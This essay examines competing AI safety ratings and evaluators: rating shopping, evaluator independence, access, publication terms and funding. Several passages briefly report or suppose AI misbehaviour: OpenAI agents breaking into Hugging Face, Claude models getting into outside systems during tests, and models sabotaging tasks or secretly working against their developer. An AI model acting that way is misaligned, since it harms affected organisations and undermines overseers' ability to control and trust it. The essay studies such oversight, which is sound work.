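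Economists have studied rating shopping most closely in credit ratings, which grade the risk that a borrower will fail to repay. The borrower, called the issuer, usually pays for the rating. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) reports that an issuer typically paid only if the agency published the rating, and could go to another agency if it disliked the rating proposed. The paper quotes a former president of Moody's, one of the largest agencies, as acknowledging that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

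Shopping can inflate published ratings even if no agency does. Skreta and Veldkamp showed this in 2009 with a model in which every agency gives an unbiased forecast and the issuer picks among them. Suppose two independent ratings have errors that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. On average, the higher of the two will exceed the true value by:

σ / √π, or about 0.56σ

If a company deserves 50 points and σ is 2, the better rating will average about 51. If σ is 15, it will average about 58. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that issuers began to shop more when assets became more complex, because complex assets are harder to assess and honest forecasts of their value differ more. By the same reasoning, AI companies would gain a lot from shopping among evaluators, whose results for one company can be far apart.

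The harm this does depends on what readers know. Bolton and colleagues assume that some investors see through inflated ratings while others, whom they call trusting, take them at face value. In their model, half of all investments are good, and each agency's assessment is correct with a fixed probability.

The same set-up works for AI models. Suppose half of all models are safe, and each evaluator honestly reports a verdict that is right 80% of the time. One evaluator will pass 20% of unsafe models. With two independent evaluators, at least one will pass 36% of them (1 − 0.8²). The table shows what this means for a reader.

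| What the reader sees | Share of such models that are unsafe |
|---|---|
| The only evaluator's verdict, which is "safe" | 20% |
| One "safe" verdict, after the developer hid any bad one | 27% |
| Two public verdicts, both "safe" | 6% |
| Two public verdicts that disagree | 50% |

Adding a second evaluator leaves a trusting reader worse off if the developer can hide a verdict, and much better off if it can't. The benefit also requires the evaluators to make different mistakes. If both rely on the same misleading document, two favourable verdicts give the reader little more evidence than one.

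Bolton and colleagues find that a market with two agencies is less efficient than a monopoly under a broad range of conditions, because a second agency gives issuers more chances to shop for a better rating. Agencies in their model can also inflate ratings. They do this more for their most important customers and in boom years, when more investors are trusting and mistakes are less likely to come to light.

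### A third credit agency

The best-known test of these ideas uses the growth of Fitch, long a distant third to Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). In the median industry, Fitch issued under a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn (2011) could compare industries in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*

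Where Fitch gained more market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and explained less of the difference in bond yields. S&P's ratings also predicted defaults less accurately. In one analysis, when Fitch's market share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as investment grade, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

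Becker and Milbourn considered whether something other than competition could explain this. Fitch's growth wasn't related to an industry's profits or its demand for debt. Companies' accounts predicted defaults no worse where Fitch's share was high, so defaults hadn't become harder to predict in general. Because later events might have drawn Fitch to certain industries, the researchers also predicted its share in each industry from its position in 1995.

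Shopping isn't an obvious explanation for the decline, since Moody's and S&P rated almost every bond that Fitch did. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a reputation for accuracy, and so gave it less reason to protect that reputation. If they are right, publishing every rating is not enough to keep ratings accurate.

On a rival view, agencies won't risk their reputations by inflating ratings, however much competition they face. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined Fitch's effect with both views in mind, so Becker and Milbourn's explanation should not be treated as settled. The effect of competition may also depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers government ratings from 2000 to 2016, reports that Moody's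 and S&P's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another agency, DBRS, did. It also found evidence that pressure from regulators made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings to win business.

The people who use ratings can unintentionally encourage ratings shopping. Until July 2005, Lehman Brothers' bond index used the lower of the Moody's and S&P ratings to decide whether a bond was investment grade. It then switched to the middle of three ratings, including Fitch's. If Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade, Fitch's rating now decided the classification, and if they agreed, it changed nothing. A Fitch rating could therefore improve a bond's classification but never worsen it. Similarly, if a firm bought AI products from any developer with a C or better from at least one evaluator, a rating from a new evaluator could make a developer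 eligible but never ineligible.

### What would count as a default in AI?

Becker and Milbourn could measure the decline in rating quality because outsiders can see when a company defaults. If ratings are informative, companies with low grades should default more often than those with high ones. This check is slow, because defaults are rare and may come years after the rating, but it gives agencies and their critics the same facts to argue about.

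For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably a record of serious incidents involving a model after its release, such as a successful cyberattack that the model helped someone carry out. Researchers could then check whether models with good safety scores had fewer incidents. They would have to allow for how much people used each model, since a popular one has more opportunities to cause harm. Wan and colleagues found that no company publishes detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model. Incident counts would also need sources besides the developers' own disclosures, because otherwise a company could look more dangerous than others just because it reported its incidents more honestly.

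Researchers also have very few models to count. If 5% of well-rated models and 10% of badly rated ones caused a serious incident within a year, a researcher would need more than 400 models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The Future of Life Institute's latest index covers nine companies.

Evaluators could get quicker feedback by predicting smaller and more frequent events. They might estimate how likely outside testers are to break a model's safeguards within six months, or how likely a company is to publish the test results it promised. xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card would have counted against any evaluator that predicted the company would keep its promise. A good record on such predictions would make an evaluator more believable, though it wouldn't show how well its ratings predict a catastrophe that has never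 happened.

### Which developers decline to take part?

In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the Transparency Index team contacted prepared reports on themselves. In 2025, seven of 23 did, a fall that Stanford CRFM reports as 74% to 30%. The larger number of companies explains little of the fall, since seven of 19 would still be 37%. All seven had also taken part in 2024.

Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese developer 01.AI declined. One company told Wan and colleagues that this type of transparency isn't appropriate for firms that sell to businesses. But IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which had the three highest scores, all sell mainly to businesses.

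Refusing to take part can benefit a company that isn't too prominent. Wan and colleagues did their own research on six of the missing developers because those companies were important, but Apple and Nvidia weren't among the six and so have no score. A company that expects to do badly may reasonably prefer no score to a low one.

The companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that Stanford researched itself averaged 25. Wan and colleagues explain the gap by saying that companies can disclose things in a report that no outsider could have found, and that companies that decline to write one may also be more secretive in general.

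There is evidence for both. On six indicators that depend on publicly available material, such as published terms of use, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. That gap is proportionally much smaller than the overall gap, so the reports themselves probably raised scores a good deal. But IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs account for much of the overall gap. The other four companies that wrote reports averaged 36.5, while Anthropic scored 46 without writing one, although it discussed its provisional scores with Stanford at length.

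The number of competing evaluators may have contributed to the refusals. Answering another hundred questions takes staff time, and one company said its team was too busy. But Stanford had also made its questions stricter, and Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data.

Participation in FLI's survey, by contrast, rose from three of seven companies for the July 2025 edition to five of eight for December, and was five of nine for July 2026. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, FLI's announcement of the December edition, Cumming (2025) called the participation of five leading companies "a win for transparency". FLI's survey is shorter, which may have helped.

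Some developers have cooperated with one evaluator and not the other. Meta wrote a report for Stanford in 2025 but ignored FLI's survey that year. Anthropic left the writing of its report to Stanford but later answered FLI's 2026 survey. This is a milder form of ratings shopping, because a company can't stop the rating but can choose which evaluator to give favourable evidence.

### Do bad ratings make companies improve?

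In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied environmental ratings written for investors. They expected companies with poor ratings to respond most, especially those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. According to Chicago Booth Review's summary of the study, *One way to tame polluters* (2015), companies with poor ratings tended to cut their toxic emissions more than those with good ratings or none. This is encouraging because the companies changed their factories' emissions as well as their reports.

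Ratings may also affect more than the company that receives them. Sharkey and Bromley looked for indirect effects of environmental ratings from KLD, a pioneer of social responsibility ratings, and Chicago Booth Review describes their research as evidence of spillovers. If AI ratings work the same way, counting only the improvements of the worst-rated developers would understate the ratings' effect.

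Six companies have been in all three editions of the Transparency Index, and their scores fit Chatterji and Toffel's pattern surprisingly well.

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | +27 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | +41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | −23 |

The two companies that started lowest gained most, and the two that started highest lost most. Some of this would happen anyway, since low scores have more room to rise and extreme scores tend to move back towards the middle. The questions also changed in 2025, but Amazon and AI21 Labs had made their large gains by 2024, when the questions were the same as in the first edition.

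The table also shows that a company with a good rating can still become less transparent. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't disclose a provider in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

Wan and colleagues claim that the index can shape companies as well as measure them, and cite AI21 Labs, Writer and IBM as evidence. Their more specific example is the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues had found no public information on this from 11 of the 16 companies that made commitments to the White House. The 2025 index found that eight of 13 companies disclosed their precautions against theft, partly because the index had prompted new disclosures. The two studies cover different companies and use different criteria, so the figures don't show how large the effect was. The research on polluters could compare rated companies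 with similar unrated ones, but Stanford has no such group to show what would have happened without the index.

Developers may also fear a bad rating more than they want an excellent one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

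FLI's index gives less support to the idea that poor ratings lead to improvement. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Meta and Z.ai each gained 0.26 points from low starting scores, but Google DeepMind gained almost as much from a higher score. xAI, which had a D, lost 0.58 points and stopped answering the survey, which shows that a company with a bad grade can withdraw instead of improving.

When companies improve, they may start with whatever is easiest. Almost all of IBM's answers to Stanford in 2025 copied the format of the examples the index team supplied. For a transparency rating this is harmless and probably useful, because the aim is to get companies to publish information in a form that others can compare. It would be more worrying in a safety rating, because a company could raise its FLI grade by publishing a whistleblowing policy long before it knew how to control a very capable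 model. The overall score would not show readers which of the two it had worked on.

Some of FLI's advice is much harder to satisfy with paperwork. In December 2025, for example, its reviewers told OpenAI to do more to prevent suicides and psychosis linked to its products. FLI and SaferAI both give companies a reason to write a safety framework, because a company without one loses marks with FLI and gets no rating from SaferAI.

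### The case for several evaluators

Independent evaluators can find what others have missed. When Wan and colleagues and their AI agent searched for the same evidence, each found some that the other had missed. SaferAI drew attention to the discretionary wording in Google DeepMind's framework in 2025, while FLI's reviewers became more critical of the framework only the following year.

A single standard could leave an error in place for years. For example, if a regulator had made ShieldGemma the only approved judge of models' responses, its tendency to miss fraud would have made the models look safe on that topic, and nobody would have had a conflicting rating to make them doubt the result.

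Even good evaluators need to correct their own standards. Earlier editions of the Transparency Index gave companies a point for describing a model's capabilities in terms as vague as "text generation". Wan and colleagues decided that such descriptions were useless to readers and now ask which capabilities the developer specifically trained for. They designed the new questions and sent them to outside reviewers within about four months. Changing a standard that governments, buyers and every major developer had already adopted would probably take much longer.

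Several tests are also harder to game than one. If evaluators use different attacks and judges, a developer gains less from training its model to resist particular attacks and has more reason to fix the underlying weakness.

Finally, readers can learn things from disagreement that a single score would hide. A buyer who sees two evaluators reach conflicting verdicts has good reason to run more tests before using the model. Similarly, a reader can learn from the disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind's ratings that one company made firmer written promises while the other published more research and test results.

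Readers benefit from competing ratings only if they can find out why the evaluators disagree. An official who sees only "20%" and "C" cannot tell a useful disagreement from a careless mistake. The reasons for SaferAI's ratings are much easier to trace than the reasons for FLI's.

### When does competition help?

Competition between evaluators works best when developers can't hide results, the evaluators make different mistakes, and someone can later check who was right. Today's company ratings meet the first condition fairly well. They meet the second only in part, since evaluators use the same documents and sometimes the same criteria, and they barely meet the third. Without that check, an evaluator can win attention with a striking grade and never learn that it was wrong. There is still a good case for keeping several company ratings, because they mostly measure different things and no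 developer can veto them.

The case for a common standard is stronger when someone has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a model is safe enough for a hospital to buy. If the buyer accepts a different test from each developer, a model only has to pass the easiest one. A shared minimum would prevent this, and evaluators could still look for problems it doesn't cover.

Private tests that a developer commissions need the most protection against shopping. For credit ratings, Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay before they see the result and that agencies disclose every rating they produce. An agreement between New York's attorney general and the three main agencies required upfront payment. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this stops agencies from inflating ratings, but issuers can still shop unless disclosure is also mandatory. Bolton and colleagues also recommend oversight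 of the agencies' methods, because upfront fees might make agencies less careful. For AI, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a shared fund that would choose and pay the assessors, so that developers couldn't pick their own.

Without rules like these, each additional private test makes a favourable result less informative. If a developer commissions five independent tests that are each right 80% of the time, an unsafe model has a 67% chance of passing at least one.

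## What makes an evaluator's rating credible?

A rating's credibility depends mainly on whether the evaluator is independent of the developer, has enough access to judge, is free to publish what it finds, and gives enough detail for others to check the result. Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. For example, SaferAI and FLI can publish whatever they like, but they see little that companies haven't chosen to disclose. A team working inside a developer sees far more, but may need the developer's permission to publish what it finds.

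### Independence from the developer

An evaluator isn't independent if it would lose something by reporting bad news, such as a fee, a consulting contract or permission to test the next model. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, suggested asking whether an auditor would stop getting work after an unfavourable report.

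An evaluator with financial ties to a company can favour it without lying, by choosing easier tests or giving it the benefit of every doubt. Readers rarely see these choices, so they should look for a statement of who paid, whether the payment depended on the findings, and what other business the two organisations do together. Without such a statement, readers can't rule out a conflict of interest, though its absence doesn't prove one. In August 2026, for example, METR helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and said that it took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

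Comparing an evaluator's results with another's can also reveal favouritism. Suppose some companies pay Evaluator A and others don't. A gives the paying companies an average of 70 points and the others 50. Evaluator B, which takes no money from any of them, gives the same two groups 60 and 50. A therefore rates its clients 10 points higher than B does, but the two agree on the other companies. A may be biased, or its clients may have shown it good evidence that B never saw. A reader could check whether the extra points come from indicators that depend on private documents. Because there are few large developers to compare, this method would detect only a large bias.

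### Sufficient access

An evaluator with too little access to a model may report that it found no danger when it had little chance of finding any. Filters in public products can hide a model's abilities, so SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training to learn what someone could do after getting around the safeguards.

The number of records an evaluator sees also limits what it can conclude. Suppose an evaluator reads n transcripts of a model's work, chosen at random, and finds no sabotage in any of them. If the true rate of sabotage is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the evaluator can't reasonably rule out:

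p ≈ 3 / n

If an evaluator reads 300 transcripts and finds no sabotage, the sabotage rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a model that does a million tasks a month inside a company could sabotage 10,000 of them. After 30,000 clean transcripts, the limit falls to 0.01%, or 100 tasks a month. Neither limit holds if the developer picks the transcripts, because the sample may leave out the worst cases.

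If an evaluator lists what it saw, readers can tell whether its access was poor. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of a risk report by Anthropic, is a good example. METR had a version of the report with five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The review also tries to mark which conclusions rest on evidence that readers can't see. Such lists are most useful when they include requests that the developer refused.

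### Freedom to publish

A developer can spoil an honest assessment by blocking it, delaying it until after a product launch, or choosing which findings to quote. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates, and had reported their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant". Readers who saw only OpenAI's summary couldn't judge whether it had good reasons for leaving findings out.

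According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers who share private information with evaluators usually do so under individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Outsiders often can't tell whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

The easiest warning sign to spot is an assessment that appears only as a paragraph in the developer's report. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when the results are suitable for release, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Announcing an assessment before it starts also helps, because readers will notice if no report follows.

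Evaluators have to withhold some things, such as instructions for making a pathogen. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information before publication, but doesn't let them remove unfavourable results. When it redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. This is particularly useful because readers can't tell from the number of redactions alone whether a report still supports its main conclusion.

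### Enough detail for others to check

If an evaluator publishes only a score, readers have to trust the evaluator completely. Readers can test whether a rating is checkable by trying to recalculate one number in it. SaferAI's rating passes this test, but FLI's passes only partly because FLI keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential.

Model tests are harder to make public, because a developer could train its model on published questions. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares models' results on those and on the tasks it shares. If a model does much better on the shared tasks, it may have seen them in training. SecureBio also gives developers only summary statistics, so that they can't train a model to pass particular tasks.

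Keeping test tasks private protects the test but prevents ordinary readers from repeating it. A second evaluator could rerun a sample of the tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publish only whether it got the same result. Until then, the first evaluator can disclose the model version, tools, settings and number of attempts. Differences in these details account for much of the disagreement between model test scores.

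### The AI Evaluator Forum's letter and its AEF-1 standard

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. On September 18, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such work credible. The signatories include the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation organisations.

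They set five conditions:

1. **Independence.** No frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator or do other significant business with it. The evaluator should accept no payment that depends on its findings, and should keep full editorial control.
2. **Differing views.** Each company should embed several organisations, and should encourage them to disclose where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
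3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. A company may redact only to protect specific interests such as security or privacy, and only within a time limit. Evaluators should also be able to speak directly to the company's board.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Companies should not sue evaluators over reasonable methods or unwelcome conclusions, and evaluators should have reason to expect that their funding will continue.
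5. **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments can see, except for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The payment rule would allow a developer to provide an evaluator's entire income, as long as the fee stayed the same whatever the evaluator found. The evaluator might still hold back criticism for fear of losing the next contract. The fourth condition is meant to address that fear, but the signatories don't specify how the funding would work or how much business counts as "significant".

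The condition on differing views would be especially useful for comparing ratings. When FLI and SaferAI disagree, they often have different evidence. Two embedded evaluators who saw the same records and published conflicting conclusions would show readers much more clearly how much depends on judgement. A joint report limited to their points of agreement would hide this.

The letter gives the Forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of terms that evaluators can adopt, and names SecureBio, METR and Transluce (a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour) as early adopters. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, describes how it applies AEF-1 under five headings: sufficient access and resources, few conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

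AEF-1 allows evaluators to be funded in different ways. SecureBio accepts payment from some for-profit firms to cover the costs of an assessment, takes none for other work, and discloses which applies. Readers comparing two evaluators that follow AEF-1 therefore still need to check who paid each one. Readers also depend on evaluators to apply the standard to themselves honestly. The letter's signatories want such terms to be enforced more strongly for both companies and evaluators.

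### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to so far

On the day the letter came out, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators could watch models develop in training, speak directly to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. This is close to the access the signatories want.

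The arrangement is weaker on independence. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work. The two companies had also formed a joint business group nine months earlier, when Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its Claude models. This very likely counts as other significant business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* made the same comparison with the letter.

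In its defence, Anthropic says that the work is urgent and that there is no settled system for funding it. The company was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits that would use their own money. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, which a small evaluator might not. But it sells services built on Claude, so a damaging report could hurt its own sales as well as its relationship with Anthropic.

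OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November 2026. The table draws on the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would catch them | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
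| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour | Covers less than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models act as intended | Lasts six weeks, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for an audience of OpenAI's own researchers |

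These agreements give OpenAI several points of view, as the signatories recommended. Apollo's terms on publication are also fairly strong. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Access is the weaker part of OpenAI's programme. OpenAI says the evaluators get some of the internal resources its researchers use. According to thezvi, they can't see the company's Slack messages and can talk only to certain people. He also says none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He considers the programme worthwhile but well short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI describes the programme as a first phase and says it must balance access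 against security and confidentiality.

Permission to interview staff is also of little use if the staff are afraid to talk. OpenAI fired three employees shortly before it reached these agreements, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, an evaluator should report how many employees declined an interview.

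### How levels of assurance would help

Miles Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state how much confidence their work supports, and their paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
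|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly examines particular systems and relies heavily on what the company says | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Uses more private information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
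| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An audit's level indicates how hard it would have been for a serious problem to go unnoticed. It isn't a safety grade, so an auditor could reach a damning conclusion at AAL-2 or a favourable one at AAL-1.

Suppose one auditor reports at AAL-1 that it found no serious problem in a company's safeguards, and another reports the same at AAL-2. Before either report, a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of such a problem. If the first auditor would find a real problem 30% of the time and never raises false alarms, its clean report lowers the chance to 23%:

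(0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70) ≈ 0.23

If the second auditor would find a real problem 80% of the time, its clean report lowers the chance that there is one to about 8%. A buyer should therefore give the two auditors' clean reports quite different weight. These detection rates are hypothetical, and Brundage and colleagues don't give any for their levels. Auditors could estimate their own rates by having someone plant flaws in a test system and counting how many they find.

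Stated levels also help readers work out why verdicts conflict. If the AAL-1 auditor found nothing and the AAL-2 auditor found a serious flaw, the most likely explanation is that the second auditor saw more. If both worked at AAL-2 and looked at the same systems, they probably disagree about methods or about what counts as serious, and a reader should compare their reasoning.

The auditors would also need to state the audit's scope and date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, for example after a company changes its model. They define an audit as work based on private information, so SaferAI's rating of published frameworks would not count as an audit, even if its marks were accurate.

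### Conflicts of interest among the raters

The company ratings avoid some of these problems because developers don't commission them. But their authors have interests and connections of their own.

SaferAI disclosed that it had contributed to the safety framework of G42, which it rated third of twelve. A reader who suspects favouritism can compare SaferAI's published reasons with the framework's text. But if SaferAI's advice reflected its own idea of good risk management, G42 would do well even with fair scorers, and disclosure can't solve that problem. The score would accurately measure how well the framework meets SaferAI's criteria, though it would be weak evidence that the criteria are good. FLI has not rated G42, so there is no FLI score to compare it with. The simplest remedy would be for people outside SaferAI to mark G42's framework using the same checklists.

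A Transparency Index author moved to Google, which the index rates, and the team disclosed the move. The index's design provides some protection against bias, since anyone can check whether Google published something it received a point for. Google's score fell in 2025, but some other companies' scores fell much further, so the drop alone is little evidence about bias either way. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry in either direction. An academic team that rates more than a dozen potential employers might find such a rule hard to follow.

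FLI's conflict of interest concerns policy more than money. FLI gives companies credit for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that it organised, and for answering its own survey, so a company can improve its grade by cooperating with FLI.

The survey is easier to defend because FLI uses the answers as evidence, and a company that tells outsiders about its whistleblowing policy is more open than one that doesn't. FLI could strengthen this defence by giving the same credit to a company that publishes the information elsewhere.

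The credit for signing the statement is harder to justify. FLI could argue that a company that would build superintelligence without knowing how to control it is acting irresponsibly, which is what FLI says the index measures. But a developer can share that concern and still oppose a ban, so the credit partly measures agreement with FLI's campaign. Signing also takes much less effort than running a safety test.

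Neither item can have much direct effect on the overall score. If each were a full indicator among the ten on information sharing, with equal weights, the two together would account for about 3.3% of the total, or 0.14 points out of 4.3. That is still enough to change the letter grade of a company near a boundary, as OpenAI was in July 2026. FLI could show whether the items changed any grades by publishing each company's score with and without them.

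### Do the evaluators think too much alike?

Critics of the evaluators also worry about shared beliefs and social ties. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its connections to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

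METR's reply addresses concerns about money better than concerns about a shared outlook. People in this field often work together. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote SaferAI's ratings, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. SaferAI's director and Stuart Russell, a member of FLI's panel, both signed the Forum's letter. If these evaluators share a mistaken idea of which risks matter, their agreement won't reveal it. They also stand to gain if governments and companies adopt their recommendations for more outside evaluation.

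But the network is broader than the criticism suggests. The letter's signatories include Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, and Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against bias in AI systems. In a field with so few specialists, author lists will inevitably overlap. An evaluator who believes AI is dangerous has a reason to be strict with every developer, so that belief wouldn't by itself favour Anthropic.

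A more specific version of the objection is that evaluators and Anthropic share ideas about what a responsible developer does, so Anthropic scores well on criteria it would have chosen for itself. The four ratings that put Anthropic first can't rule this out. METR may provide better evidence. Tom's Guide reports that METR is investigating how Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during tests, and readers will be able to compare its treatment of Anthropic with its report on OpenAI's agents. Panels could also include qualified people who doubt the evaluators' assumptions and publish their dissent.

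### Access is not the same as evidence

Another objection is that an evaluator could spend months inside a company and still not know whether its models are safe. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about situations outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to systems of several AI agents, because more things can vary.

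These difficulties are good reasons to distrust a company that advertises how many outsiders it has given access, but they don't justify limiting access. An evaluator with less access would face the same difficulties and have fewer ways to notice them. Training records, for instance, let an evaluator check whether a model behaves well only because it was trained on similar tests.

Access to a developer adds more to an evaluator's credibility when the evaluator states a claim in advance, along with what evidence would disprove it. Apollo's work at OpenAI comes close to this. Apollo will assess four specific claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers and that models haven't tried to do so during internal use. Readers will be able to see which claims withstood testing and which Apollo couldn't test. A general report that a company has a strong safety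 culture would be much harder to disprove.

### Who should pay?

Evaluators need money from somewhere, and each source creates a different pressure.

| Who pays | Example | Main danger | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Anthropic funds Accenture's work | The evaluator goes easy on a client it wants to keep | Long contracts with fixed fees, and full disclosure |
| A pooled fund | Koivula and Tlaie's proposal | Developers influence which evaluators the fund supports | An independent board and compulsory contributions |
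| Philanthropy | METR | Donors lose interest or favour their own concerns | Many donors, with their names public |
| Government | The UK's AI Security Institute | Politicians change priorities or protect national companies | Legal independence and a stable budget |

Developer funding is the quickest to arrange and probably the largest. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, though it announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, warned in CNBC's report that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue could start "rubber-stamping" to stay in favour.

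Philanthropy has paid for much of the criticism that developers wouldn't have commissioned, but donors can have conflicts of interest too. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Brundage says these donors know the problems from the inside and want more accountability. They may also own shares in a company that AVERI's proposals would affect, so AVERI should disclose how much of its money comes from each company's staff. For-profit evaluators can also raise money from investors. Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, but its investors will eventually expect it to earn that money back from customers.

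A government can fund work that no developer or donor would, and can handle secrets that a company wouldn't share with a rival's contractor. But evaluators it funds would depend on politicians. In the United States, the president has so far preferred to let AI companies regulate themselves, so a public evaluator there might have little freedom to slow a release. A law mandating audits could require developers to give evaluators access regardless of who pays for the work.

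Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund and take Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which test machinery and vehicles, as a model for building trusted institutions before a disaster. The fund would reduce the income an evaluator risks by publishing an unfavourable report. Suppose an evaluator gets a quarter of its income from each of four developers. If its report angers one and it loses the contract, it loses that quarter. If all four developers instead pay into a fund that assigns the work, the angry developer can't withdraw its fee from that evaluator in particular. It could still stop contributing altogether, so the protection is complete only if contributions are compulsory.

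A compulsory pooled fund looks like the best of the four for embedded evaluation, which is expensive and needs the developer's cooperation. Ratings based on public documents cost far less and need no one's permission, so philanthropic donors can fund them, preferably several with different views. Anthropic has said it wants pooled or government sources to fund independent evaluation in the long term. Until then, criticism in Accenture's findings on Claude deserves more weight than praise, because Accenture has little to gain from criticising a client.

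## Are laws and industry bodies creating a common yardstick?

Rules can standardise four parts of a safety rating. Disclosure rules give every evaluator the same starting evidence. Testing rules specify, for example, how many attempts an attacker gets and who judges the responses. Rules on evaluators set out who is qualified and independent enough to do the work. Rules on verdicts make a pass equally hard to earn from any evaluator.

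American states and the EU have gone furthest on disclosure and have begun to regulate evaluators. The measures on testing are mostly voluntary guidance, and no measure adopted so far makes different evaluators' ratings comparable.

### Disclosure rules in three American states

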